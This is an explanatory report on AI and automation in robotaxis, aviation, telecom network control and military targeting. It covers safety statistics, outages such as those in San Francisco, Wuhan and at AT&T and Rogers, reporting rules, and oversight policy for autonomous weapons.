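| California's permit rules | Adopted in April, with some provisions phased in later |
| China's model approval and local pilots | In force |
| China's standard for driver assistance, GB 47955 | Mandatory, but still approaching in November |
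| China's standard for Levels 3 and 4 | Published in August; applies from 1 July 2027 |

Neither country has a national test of driverless performance in force yet. China has written one and set a date for it to take effect, while the United States relies on state permits. The US Department of Transportation wants Congress to create a voluntary national pilot program that would override state laws. If Congress agrees before a federal performance standard exists, participating companies could avoid California's checks without facing equivalent federal ones. Chinese robotaxi companies also face a US ban on Chinese connected-car software.

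### How many miles would prove safety

China's standard requires automated cars to be as safe as a human driver, which is difficult to demonstrate on the road because deaths are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated how many miles of test driving a demonstration would take, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose that a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. Over *m* miles it should cause 1.09 × *m* / 100,000,000 deaths on average. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none is *e* raised to the negative of that number. For 95 percent confidence that the fleet is safer, this probability must fall to 5 percent:

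*e*^(−1.09*m*/100,000,000) = 0.05

The expected number of deaths must then be about 3, because *e*^(−3) is roughly 0.05. Dividing 3 by the human rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two it rises to about 578 million. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20 percent takes about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs roughly 96 deaths. California's 50,000 test miles are too few to provide this evidence, so its permits have to rely on the safety case.

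The calculation also assumes that the software and the roads stay the same. Companies update their software often, and miles driven by an old version are good evidence about a new one only if the two behave alike. The human death rate also includes drunk drivers, old cars and fast rural roads, so a robotaxi that keeps to city streets might have a lower death rate than the national average without driving any better than a sober person would there.

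### What the robotaxi data show

Waymo reports that its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. But the calculation requires that there were no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but a count of crashes regardless of fault has to include it.

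Injuries and insurance claims are common enough to support firmer comparisons. Waymo's newest figures compare its crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in its operating areas. An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives its main results. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers, matched by postcode. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises that comparison, which included a second group of drivers in newer cars with modern driver assistance.

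| Data | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million, five metropolitan areas | Average human drivers in the same areas | 82% in injury crashes; 95% in crashes with serious injury or worse |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Human crash benchmarks | 85% in suspected serious injuries; 92% in pedestrian crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million, four cities | All human drivers, matched by postcode | 88% in property claims; 92% in injury claims |
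| Insurance claims | The same miles | Drivers of newer cars | 86% in property claims; 90% in injury claims |

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95 percent reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of about 58. Chance has a large effect on so small a count, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, even if the estimate for human drivers is exact. This is still strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on the roads where they operate.

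Waymo's data are weaker evidence about other roads and other companies. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are rare. An earlier edition of the data used human crash rates for surface streets, which would be a poor guide to freeways. Waymo also wrote or co-wrote the main studies, although it must report its crashes to NHTSA. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) partly checks Waymo's findings by comparing the mix of crash types in the federal reports of every company that files them. Driverless cars had relatively few intersection and single-vehicle crashes, which agrees with Waymo's findings, but the method cannot show whether crashes are rarer overall.

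Baidu, the Chinese technology company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxis, reports more than 240 million driverless kilometres, or about 150 million miles. To show that the cars are safer than human drivers, Baidu would also have to publish their crashes and a comparable crash rate for human drivers.

### The San Francisco power cut

Crash data do not include cars that stop in the wrong place without harming anyone. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left its traffic lights dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the car sometimes sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited in traffic.

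Waymo later told a city hearing that about 70 people were on duty at any time to help its worldwide fleet. By a rough calculation, if each request took one minute and 100 arrived every minute, the queue would grow by 30 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars would be waiting, and a car making a new request would wait more than four minutes for help.

The mobile network failed as well. Most cars that lost their connection pulled over and parked, but the city had 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Officials struggled to reach the company. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck headed to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo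 suspended its service at 6 p.m.

Experts disagreed about how much the cars should rely on human help. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wanted federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile signal and blamed regulators for requiring a connection. More staff would shorten the queue for help, but they cannot help a car that has no signal, so cars also need a fallback that works without remote staff.

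California's new rules followed in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, report immobilised cars, and train their remote staff to specified standards. Local officials can close an area electronically, and companies must tell their cars to leave it within two minutes. The power cut probably strengthened the case for rules that were already planned, but the DMV does not name it as the reason for them, and the closures implement a 2024 state law. The closures also have the weakness that the San Francisco power cut exposed, because a car without a connection cannot receive the order to leave.

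The problem returned on 4 July 2026, when stalled Waymos added to gridlock during the holiday celebrations. Lurie then asked the state for tighter robotaxi rules for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). NHTSA warned developers on 8 July that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency services.

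### The Wuhan outage

The largest documented Chinese robotaxi failure of the period began on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on the streets of Wuhan. The city's police blamed a "system failure", according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). One passenger saw an on-screen message that help would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard from customer service that the network had failed, and got out and walked away. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) relays this account along with a police statement that nobody was hurt. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, writes that the emergency-call function failed in some cars and that rear-end collisions were reported.

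An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily thought the cars had probably triggered their own safety checks and stopped as designed. If so, the fallback worked in each car but still caused problems for the city. Baidu had not published the cause by early September, so the insider's account is unconfirmed. Waymo, by contrast, gave its own account of the San Francisco failure within three days.

The authorities responded by restricting the whole industry. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says regulators stopped issuing new Level 4 licences and told local governments to review their own pilots. Existing services in other cities continued. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the freeze, but in July *La Chine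 autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China was authorising robotaxis again. In August, Apollo Go restarted in some of Wuhan's outer districts, away from the busiest roads.

As background to the August safety standard, the Straits Times mentions a fatal 2025 crash of a Xiaomi car in assisted-driving mode, after which Beijing promised stricter enforcement, rather than the Wuhan outage. The documented effects of the outage are therefore temporary restrictions and local inspections. The new standard may not prevent another such outage. Simulation, track and road tests can show how one car behaves, but they will not reveal a fault in a shared service that stops a hundred cars at once unless someone designs a test for that.

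### Why aircraft software is harder to certify

Aviation authorities approve each type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and they examine its software as part of the design. The usual software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace every requirement through the design to the code and tests, and to trace the code back to the requirements. For example, an alarm may be required to sound if the aircraft descends below a set height with its wheels up. An inspector can find the code that implements this requirement, check its tests, and question any code that serves no requirement.

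A neural network trained to recognise runways has no such lines. Training spreads the ability across millions of numerical weights, and nobody can say which of them correspond to "detect a runway in fog". Measuring how much of the code the tests have run is no longer useful either. The network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so a test with one clear photograph can run almost all of the code without showing whether the network can detect a runway in fog.

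Authorities generally expect a catastrophic failure of a large airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Flight testing cannot demonstrate this. By the calculation RAND used for cars, it would take about 3 billion hours without a failure to show it with 95 percent confidence. Mathematical proof can help with small networks. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved some safety properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, but networks that interpret camera images are vastly larger.

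The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap separates learned AI, whose training ends before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Inspectors can at least test a fixed version of learned AI. The FAA wants to start with lower-risk uses and build on existing certification methods, but the roadmap is a plan and creates no new route to approval.

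The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further in describing what could replace line-by-line tracing. Its 2024 concept paper proposes "learning assurance", in which developers define the operating domain, show that the training data cover it, test the network on separate data, and verify that the installed version behaves like the trained one. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed regulatory text for trustworthy AI in aviation.

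The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) has so far regulated case by case. In October 2023 it certified the EHang EH216-S, a two-seat aircraft without a pilot on board, under special conditions written for that model. The aircraft follows preplanned routes and is supervised from the ground, so its approval does not settle how to certify a learned system that makes its own flight decisions. The CAAC's more recent plan for "AI plus civil aviation" mainly promotes adoption, much as China's energy plan does.

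### Trains and ships

Trains are easier to automate because the track steers them and signals keep them apart. China's Beijing–Zhangjiakou line has run automatically controlled trains at up to 350 kilometres an hour since 2019, with a driver on board. American law requires many main lines to have positive train control, which brakes a train before it passes a stop signal or takes a curve too fast. Both systems depend mainly on fixed rules. Machine learning is more useful for inspecting track or spotting obstacles, where it can add a warning without replacing the signals.

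Ships have more time to react than cars, but they meet other vessels on open water without lanes. The Chinese container ship *Zhi Fei*, in service since 2022, can sail under crew control, under remote control or autonomously. The international collision rules require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". This duty was written for people, and it is unclear how far cameras and microphones can satisfy it. The International Maritime Organization has been drafting a code for autonomous ships to answer such questions.

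## Telephone and data networks

A driverless car can reach a remote employee for help only over a mobile network. Such a network has three main parts. Cell sites exchange radio signals with phones and other devices. Fibre and microwave links carry traffic between the cell sites and the core, a group of central computers that identifies each user and connects calls. A fault at one cell site usually affects a neighbourhood, but one in the core can cut off a whole country.

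### Where operators use AI

Operators use machine learning to predict how busy each cell site will be, so that other software can switch off some of the radio equipment in quiet hours. In tests in Wuhan and Hefei, China Mobile cut base stations' energy use by 10.4 and 10.8 percent, according to Mobile World Live's *China Mobile and Huawei unveil world's largest commercial 5G-A intelligentRAN network*. These are the companies' own figures. If the forecast misses a late-night crowd, some people will be unable to connect until the equipment is back on.

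Software can also tilt an antenna or reshape its beam to cover a different area. Another job is fault diagnosis. One cut cable can set off hundreds of alarms, and an engineer has to find their shared cause. A December 2025 case study by the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, describes a "Digital Employee" that China Mobile built with the equipment maker ZTE. It uses a neural network, a language model and a map of the equipment's connections to pick the most likely cause and propose a temporary fix.

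Routing software chooses the path that data takes between cities, and a model can move traffic off a link before the link fills up. Intrusion detection looks for unusual logins or messages between machines. Like fault detection in a factory, it is prone to false alarms, and if the software blocks suspicious users automatically, each one disconnects a legitimate user. Operators increasingly run several of these programs from one place. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) covers Verizon's national rollout of an Ericsson controller with applications for antenna shaping, traffic steering, anomaly detection and fault diagnosis.

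### A control loop, step by step

Suppose that a storm knocks out one cell site and software tries to cover the gap. The numbers here are invented.

1. **Observe.** The software collects signal strength, the number of connected phones and the share of dropped calls from every site in the area. One site has stopped reporting.
2. **Infer.** A model concludes that the site has lost power, and has not merely lost the link that carries its reports. It estimates that tilting two neighbouring antennas up by 3 degrees would cover most of the gap.
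3. **Change settings.** A fixed rule confirms that 3 degrees is within the permitted range. The controller saves the old settings and sends the new ones.
4. **Check.** The neighbouring sites dropped 0.5 percent of calls before the change. The operator has set a limit of 1 percent.
5. **Roll back.** If dropped calls exceed the limit, the controller restores the saved settings and alerts an engineer.

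The check is difficult to do reliably. A site that handles 200 calls in 15 minutes would drop one call on average at the old rate and two at the limit, and a difference that small often occurs by chance. The controller must either wait longer, which leaves any bad setting in place, or pool results from many sites. A second loop may also be adjusting the same antennas to save energy, in which case neither loop can isolate the effect of its own change.

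Rolling back a change restores the settings but not the calls and connections that the change has already broken. The China Mobile Research Institute's *China Mobile perspectives and practices on cloud native and AI native Evolution* (2026) lists a related weakness in its current network, where modules that hold information about live connections make upgrades and migrations risky.

### Levels of network autonomy

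TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, sorts network automation into six levels. 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, has a similar scale.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Displays data | Run the network by hand |
| 1 | Carries out repetitive steps that people have scripted | Everything else |
| 2 | Carries out changes and does part of the monitoring | Analyse problems and decide |
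| 3 | Monitors, and helps to analyse and decide | Set the goals and oversee decisions |
| 4 | Monitors, analyses, decides and acts in a given scenario | Set the goals, with help from the system |
| 5 | Also sets its own goals, in every scenario | Nothing |

A Level 4 claim usually covers one task in one part of the network. STL Partners' *China Mobile* counts 13 Level 4 scenarios that the operator had announced by June 2025, seven of them for removing faults or improving performance. China Mobile also reported that a system developed with Huawei repaired every software fault in its data network through closed-loop automation. That result would be impressive if correct, but China Mobile measured it itself, and the claim does not cover any faults the system may have caused. TM Forum gave China Mobile an award for reaching Level 4 in its operations centres (TM Forum, *China Mobile achieves Level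 4 AN in network operation center*).

Most operators are far behind. *Navigating autonomous networks*, an IBM Institute for Business Value report based on research with TM Forum, put the average at 1.9. Reuters' *AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away* reports that in the United States, AT&T's software reads trouble tickets, identifies possible fixes and sometimes makes the repair itself, while T-Mobile's adjusts antennas when nearby sites fail. In the same article, AT&T's technology chief, Jeremy Legg, said that complex problems still need people.

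T-Mobile's evidence comes from a winter storm in January 2026. Its technology chief told Reuters that the software restored coverage to about 66 percent of customers within an hour and 90 percent within eight. EconoTimes' *AT&T, T-Mobile Expand AI Network Tasks* (2026) points out that T-Mobile's own published figures were 68 and 98 percent. Neither pair of figures shows how many customers would have regained service without the software.

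### How one bad setting cut off AT&T

The best-documented American case is the AT&T outage of 22 February 2024. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, reconstructed it in *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024).

At 2:42 a.m. Central Time, an AT&T employee added a device to the live network during routine maintenance. Another employee had misconfigured it, and nobody had done the peer review that AT&T's procedures required. The next device in the network lacked a control that would have stopped the error, so it passed the bad traffic on. An automatic safeguard then cut the network's core off from the cell sites. By 2:45, every phone on the network had lost voice and 5G data service.

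Engineers took almost two hours to undo the change. By then more than 125 million devices had to register with the network again, and they all tried at once. A system that registered 10,000 devices a second would need about three and a half hours to register them all, even if no device had to try twice. AT&T's registrations did not return to normal until 12:30 p.m., and restoring full service took more than 12 hours. The outage blocked over 92 million calls, including more than 25,000 to the emergency number 911.

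The FCC found no involvement of AI. People made the original error, and an automatic shutdown, built into the network as a protective measure, spread its effects. The shutdown kept the fault from reaching other systems, but it also left callers without service. An AI controller that can change core settings would add another possible source of the first error, and with the same missing control and overloaded registration system, its mistakes would do just as much harm.

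Software played a larger part in an earlier Canadian outage. In July 2022, more than 12 million Rogers customers lost service during the sixth phase of a seven-phase network upgrade. Rogers had rated the whole upgrade as high risk, but after the earlier phases succeeded, a risk-assessment algorithm lowered the sixth to "Low". Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or seek higher approval. They deleted a filter, which let a flood of routing data reach the core routers and crash them within minutes. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's regulator, does not describe the algorithm as AI. But a machine-learning model could easily make the same mistake, because five successful changes are poor evidence about a sixth that does something different.

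Rogers engineers then took about 14 hours to identify the cause because their access to the routers ran through the network that had just failed. An automatic rollback controller would also need a separate connection to work during such a failure.

### Releasing a change in stages

Operators can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few sites first. Suppose an update would disable every site in a network of 10,000. If the operator starts with 1 percent of the sites and stops when they fail, the update disables 100 sites instead of all 10,000.

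The first stage of an update can miss a fault that appears only on certain equipment. If 200 of the 10,000 sites use a rare type of antenna and the update breaks only those, a random first batch of 100 has about a 13 percent chance of containing none of them. The operator would then see no faults and continue. A first batch that includes every type of equipment avoids this problem. Waiting through a busy evening before the second stage helps reveal faults that appear only under heavy load.

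Staging gives less protection in the core, where one piece of equipment may serve the whole country, as AT&T discovered. It also does nothing about faults already installed. Telstra's nationwide outage in Australia in July 2026 began in equipment that keeps the network's clocks synchronised, and it disrupted payment terminals and transport as well as phones, according to Telecompaper's *Telstra blames software defect for nationwide mobile outage*. The supplier had warned at the start of the year that the equipment needed an upgrade or replacement. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Telstra, Verizon, AT&T* reports that Telstra admitted ignoring the warning.

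After the AT&T outage, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024) recommended laboratory tests, tests after each change and a written plan for undoing the change. It noted that these practices had existed in the industry for almost a decade or more. The FCC encouraged carriers to follow them but did not require it.

### Duties in the United States, China and the European Union

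| Duty | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage reporting | Notice within 120 minutes of discovery, first report within 72 hours, final report within 30 days | Within one hour for serious incidents at designated critical infrastructure | Warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report a month later |
| Emergency calls | Carry 911 calls, including those of other carriers' customers; alert 911 centres to outages | Free calls to police, fire and ambulance; keep the lines open | Free calls to 112; take all necessary measures to keep access uninterrupted |
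| Network security | Narrow rules on particular risks | Protection duties and yearly assessments for critical infrastructure | General duty to manage risks |
| AI in network control | No specific federal rule | General provisions on AI risk; no specific test for these models | Future duties for some safety components |

The American deadlines apply to mobile outages that last at least 30 minutes and meet a size threshold, such as 900,000 user minutes, which is equivalent to 30,000 people losing service for half an hour. When the FCC activates its separate reporting system for a disaster area, carriers there must also file daily reports on their networks' condition. The FCC adopted a broader security duty in January 2025, after the Chinese-linked Salt Typhoon intrusions into American carriers, but withdrew it that November.

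China's deadlines come from national rules on cybersecurity incidents that took effect in November 2025. The rules cover software defects and equipment failures as well as attacks. The EU's reporting and security duties come from its NIS2 directive, which each member state puts into its own law.

Emergency calls can fail even when carriers have a clear duty to carry them. A phone that has lost its own carrier normally switches to "SOS" mode and can place emergency calls through any other network in range. During the AT&T outage, however, some phones in this mode could not reach 911 because they connected to AT&T's own cell sites, which were still transmitting although the core network could not carry calls. Xona Partners recommends that Rogers test emergency calling in this condition.

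### The model behind the outage

All three systems require reports based on a failure's effect, so a model failure without a large effect need not be reported. If a faulty model disables 100 American cell sites and the operator stops it after 20 minutes, the carrier does not have to report an outage. Yet this is the warning that other carriers using the same model would most want.

Carriers do report longer outages to the FCC, but American rules do not specifically require them to identify the model involved, preserve its inputs or show that anyone tested it beforehand. The FCC also presumes that outage reports are confidential. When Verizon's network failed for at least ten hours on 14 January 2026, the company attributed the failure only to "a software issue", according to NPR's *Verizon just had a big outage. Here's what we know* (2026). Two days later, the House Committee on Homeland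 Security complained in its *Letter to Verizon* (2026) that the public still had no sufficient explanation. "A software issue" could mean a mistyped setting or a faulty AI controller, and Verizon had not made public by then which it was.

The EU's AI Act will close only part of this gap. It classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public telephone networks, and suppliers of such systems will have to report serious disruptions. But the act describes safety components as parts that protect people or equipment and that the network can function without. A model that routes everyday network traffic probably doesn't fit this description, even though its failure could cut off communications across a city. The act also excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

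Regulators could learn much more from the outage reports they already collect. A final report could state whether software proposed, approved or made the change that caused the outage, which version was running, and why the checks did not stop the change. In the Rogers outage, these details would have led regulators directly to the risk algorithm.

### What else stops working

Power grids and mobile networks depend on each other. Utilities use communications links to read remote equipment and direct repair crews. Many large utilities own private networks, but crews and smaller companies often rely on commercial carriers. Cell sites need electricity, and most have batteries for only a few hours, so a long power cut can disable the phone service that crews need to restore power.

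Like the robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco, ordinary fleets can depend on a signal. Forrester's *Verizon Outage Reignites Reliability Concerns* notes that some companies use mobile networks to track and direct their vehicles.

Emergency services can lose a network even when they have priority on it. More than 23,000 American public safety organisations use FirstNet, a service that AT&T runs for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AT&T Network Outage*. AT&T restored FirstNet's equipment first, by 5 a.m., but did not begin notifying FirstNet users of the outage until 5:53. During the Verizon outage, the Virginia Department of Health's critical infrastructure notice, *Nationwide Verizon Outage* (2026), listed the cause and restoration time as unknown.

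Armed forces have their own protected networks, but their bases and suppliers also use commercial ones, so an outage during a crisis could raise the same suspicion of an attack as an intruder in a base's power supply. AT&T did not say publicly that a cyberattack had not caused its outage until 16 hours after phone service failed. In *Eight outages in six days*, Nandlall (2026) considers both a coordinated attack and faster software changes as possible causes of the system failures at Microsoft, Apple and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which occurred within days of one another in November 2026.

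## Autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting

Armed forces take a target through roughly five steps: detection, classification, nomination, approval and strike. Suppose an army is hunting a mobile missile launcher. A drone's camera picks up a vehicle under some trees, and software compares its shape with stored examples and labels it a launcher. The software then nominates it by adding it to a list of proposed targets, with its location, a suitable weapon and an estimate of how many civilians are nearby. An officer checks the nomination against other intelligence and the rules of engagement, and then orders the strike.

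| Step | With a decision-support system | With an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software searches images and signals | The weapon's own sensors search an area |
| Classification | Software labels the object, and an analyst may check the label | The weapon compares the object with a stored description |
| Nomination | Software proposes the target and often the means of attack | No separate step |
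| Approval | An officer accepts or rejects each target | A commander approves the mission beforehand, without knowing the individual target |
| Strike | A person orders it | The weapon attacks, and a supervisor may be able to stop it |

An autonomous weapon removes human judgment about the individual target. The commander still chooses the area, the time and the kind of target, but nobody checks whether a particular vehicle is a launcher or a timber lorry. A decision-support system leaves that judgment to a person but can reduce the time available to make it. An officer who reviews 60 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift has ten minutes for each, but only 36 seconds if software raises the number to 1,000.

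Suppose also that one nomination in ten is wrong, and that the officer catches 80% of the errors with ten minutes to review each nomination but only 20% with 36 seconds. About one wrong target then gets through in the slow shift and 80 in the fast one. These numbers are invented, but they show that a faster system can produce many more mistaken strikes even if it is just as accurate and a person approves every strike.

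Some weapons fall between the two types. A pilot may pick out a tank on a screen, then let software steer the drone over the last few hundred metres once jamming has cut the radio link. The pilot has chosen the target but can no longer call off the strike if a civilian car pulls up beside the tank.

### Who trusts the machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice from a human analyst or an AI. Participants first judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Some then received a suggestion from one of the two advisers, with varying descriptions of how well tested the adviser was, and everyone could change their answer. The researchers measured how often people switched and compared this with what participants already knew about AI.

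People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Harder tasks, low confidence in one's own judgment and a better description of the adviser also affected how readily people changed their answers.

The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the experiment cannot show how often trained officers would defer to a targeting system. But it suggests that a short introductory course could do harm if it teaches operators enough to trust the software but not enough to recognize when it fails.

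### The dispute over Lavender

The most detailed public account of AI-assisted targeting in war concerns Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Israeli military has described a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", that helps it produce targets quickly. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on a second system, Lavender, for *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

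According to these officers, Lavender rated the people of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the military had checked a sample early in the war and found the system wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate had held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

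| Point | The officers' account | The military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that marks suspected militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence |
| Its output | Treated almost as an order during the first weeks | Not a list of confirmed militants whom forces may attack |
| Human review | Often about 20 seconds | Analysts must examine each target independently |

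Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because Israel has not published the system's records. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a rule may require an independent examination that officers under pressure do not carry out. The records would need to show how long each review took and how many nominations officers rejected, because even a complete set of approvals would not prove that anyone had exercised judgment.

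The number of civilian deaths does not measure how much the software contributed to them either. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) notes that the rise in deaths fuelled fears about the software, but commanders also decided which buildings to bomb and how many civilian deaths to accept.

### Why armies want autonomy, and the legal objection

Speed matters most in defence. A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to several incoming missiles, too little time for a person to approve each shot. Militaries therefore used automatic defensive guns long before modern machine learning.

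Jamming is a newer reason to make weapons autonomous. Drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Most of them need a working link to a pilot, which jamming can break. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reported in 2025 that software which guides a drone to its target could raise its success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At 15 percent, an army needs nearly seven drones on average for each hit, and at 75 percent it needs fewer than two. These are wartime estimates rather than results of a controlled trial, but even half that advantage would be hard for any army to give up.

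Armed forces also want to expose fewer soldiers to danger. A remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot away from the target, so autonomy adds less protection than it may seem to. The larger benefit of autonomy is that one person can supervise many machines, which matters to an army short of trained pilots.

The legal objection to autonomous weapons rests on the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions. The rule against excessive harm is the hardest to program, because the military value of destroying a bridge, for example, can change within an hour and no sensor can measure it. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and critics of autonomous weapons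 argue that only a person can fulfil that duty. They also argue that if a machine chooses the target, a court may find that nobody intended the crime.

Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that the commander still decides to attack when activating the weapon, and that the law binds the commander, not the machine. They also argue that a precise weapon without fear or anger might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. Both arguments depend on what the commander can foresee. A commander who sends a weapon against tanks in an empty desert for 20 minutes knows nearly everything that matters, but one who releases it over a city for two days to find armed men cannot predict the attacks it will make, and so cannot weigh the harm they will cause.

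In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross similarly proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limit the targets, duration, area and circumstances of use for the rest. This seems to be the strongest version of the legal argument, because it allows for missile defence and would still hold if machines became good at recognising objects.

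### Directive 3000.09

American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each target. A commander can satisfy it by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon.

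The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three officials must approve it again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Lawyers must also review it for compliance with the laws of war.

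Testing must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or get more input from an operator. This is one of the directive's most useful requirements, because these limits can be built into the weapon and still work after it loses its communications link. If a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially from what the reviewers approved, the weapon must go through the senior review again. When a weapon's software changes every week, whoever decides which changes are substantial has a lot of control over how often it is reviewed.

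Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks by striking objects rather than people. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms at all.

It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which can exempt targeting software. A program like Lavender would not need the three approvals if the Pentagon classed it as a source of advice, even if it proposed a thousand people a day as targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right, and that regulators should treat it as one. That would close the gap, though regulators would still have to decide how much advice a database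 can give before it counts as a weapon.

### What changed in Washington in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems as having a human in the loop who initiates actions, and future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine was describing possible future systems.

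The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter about the danger of a rapid revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to American policy.

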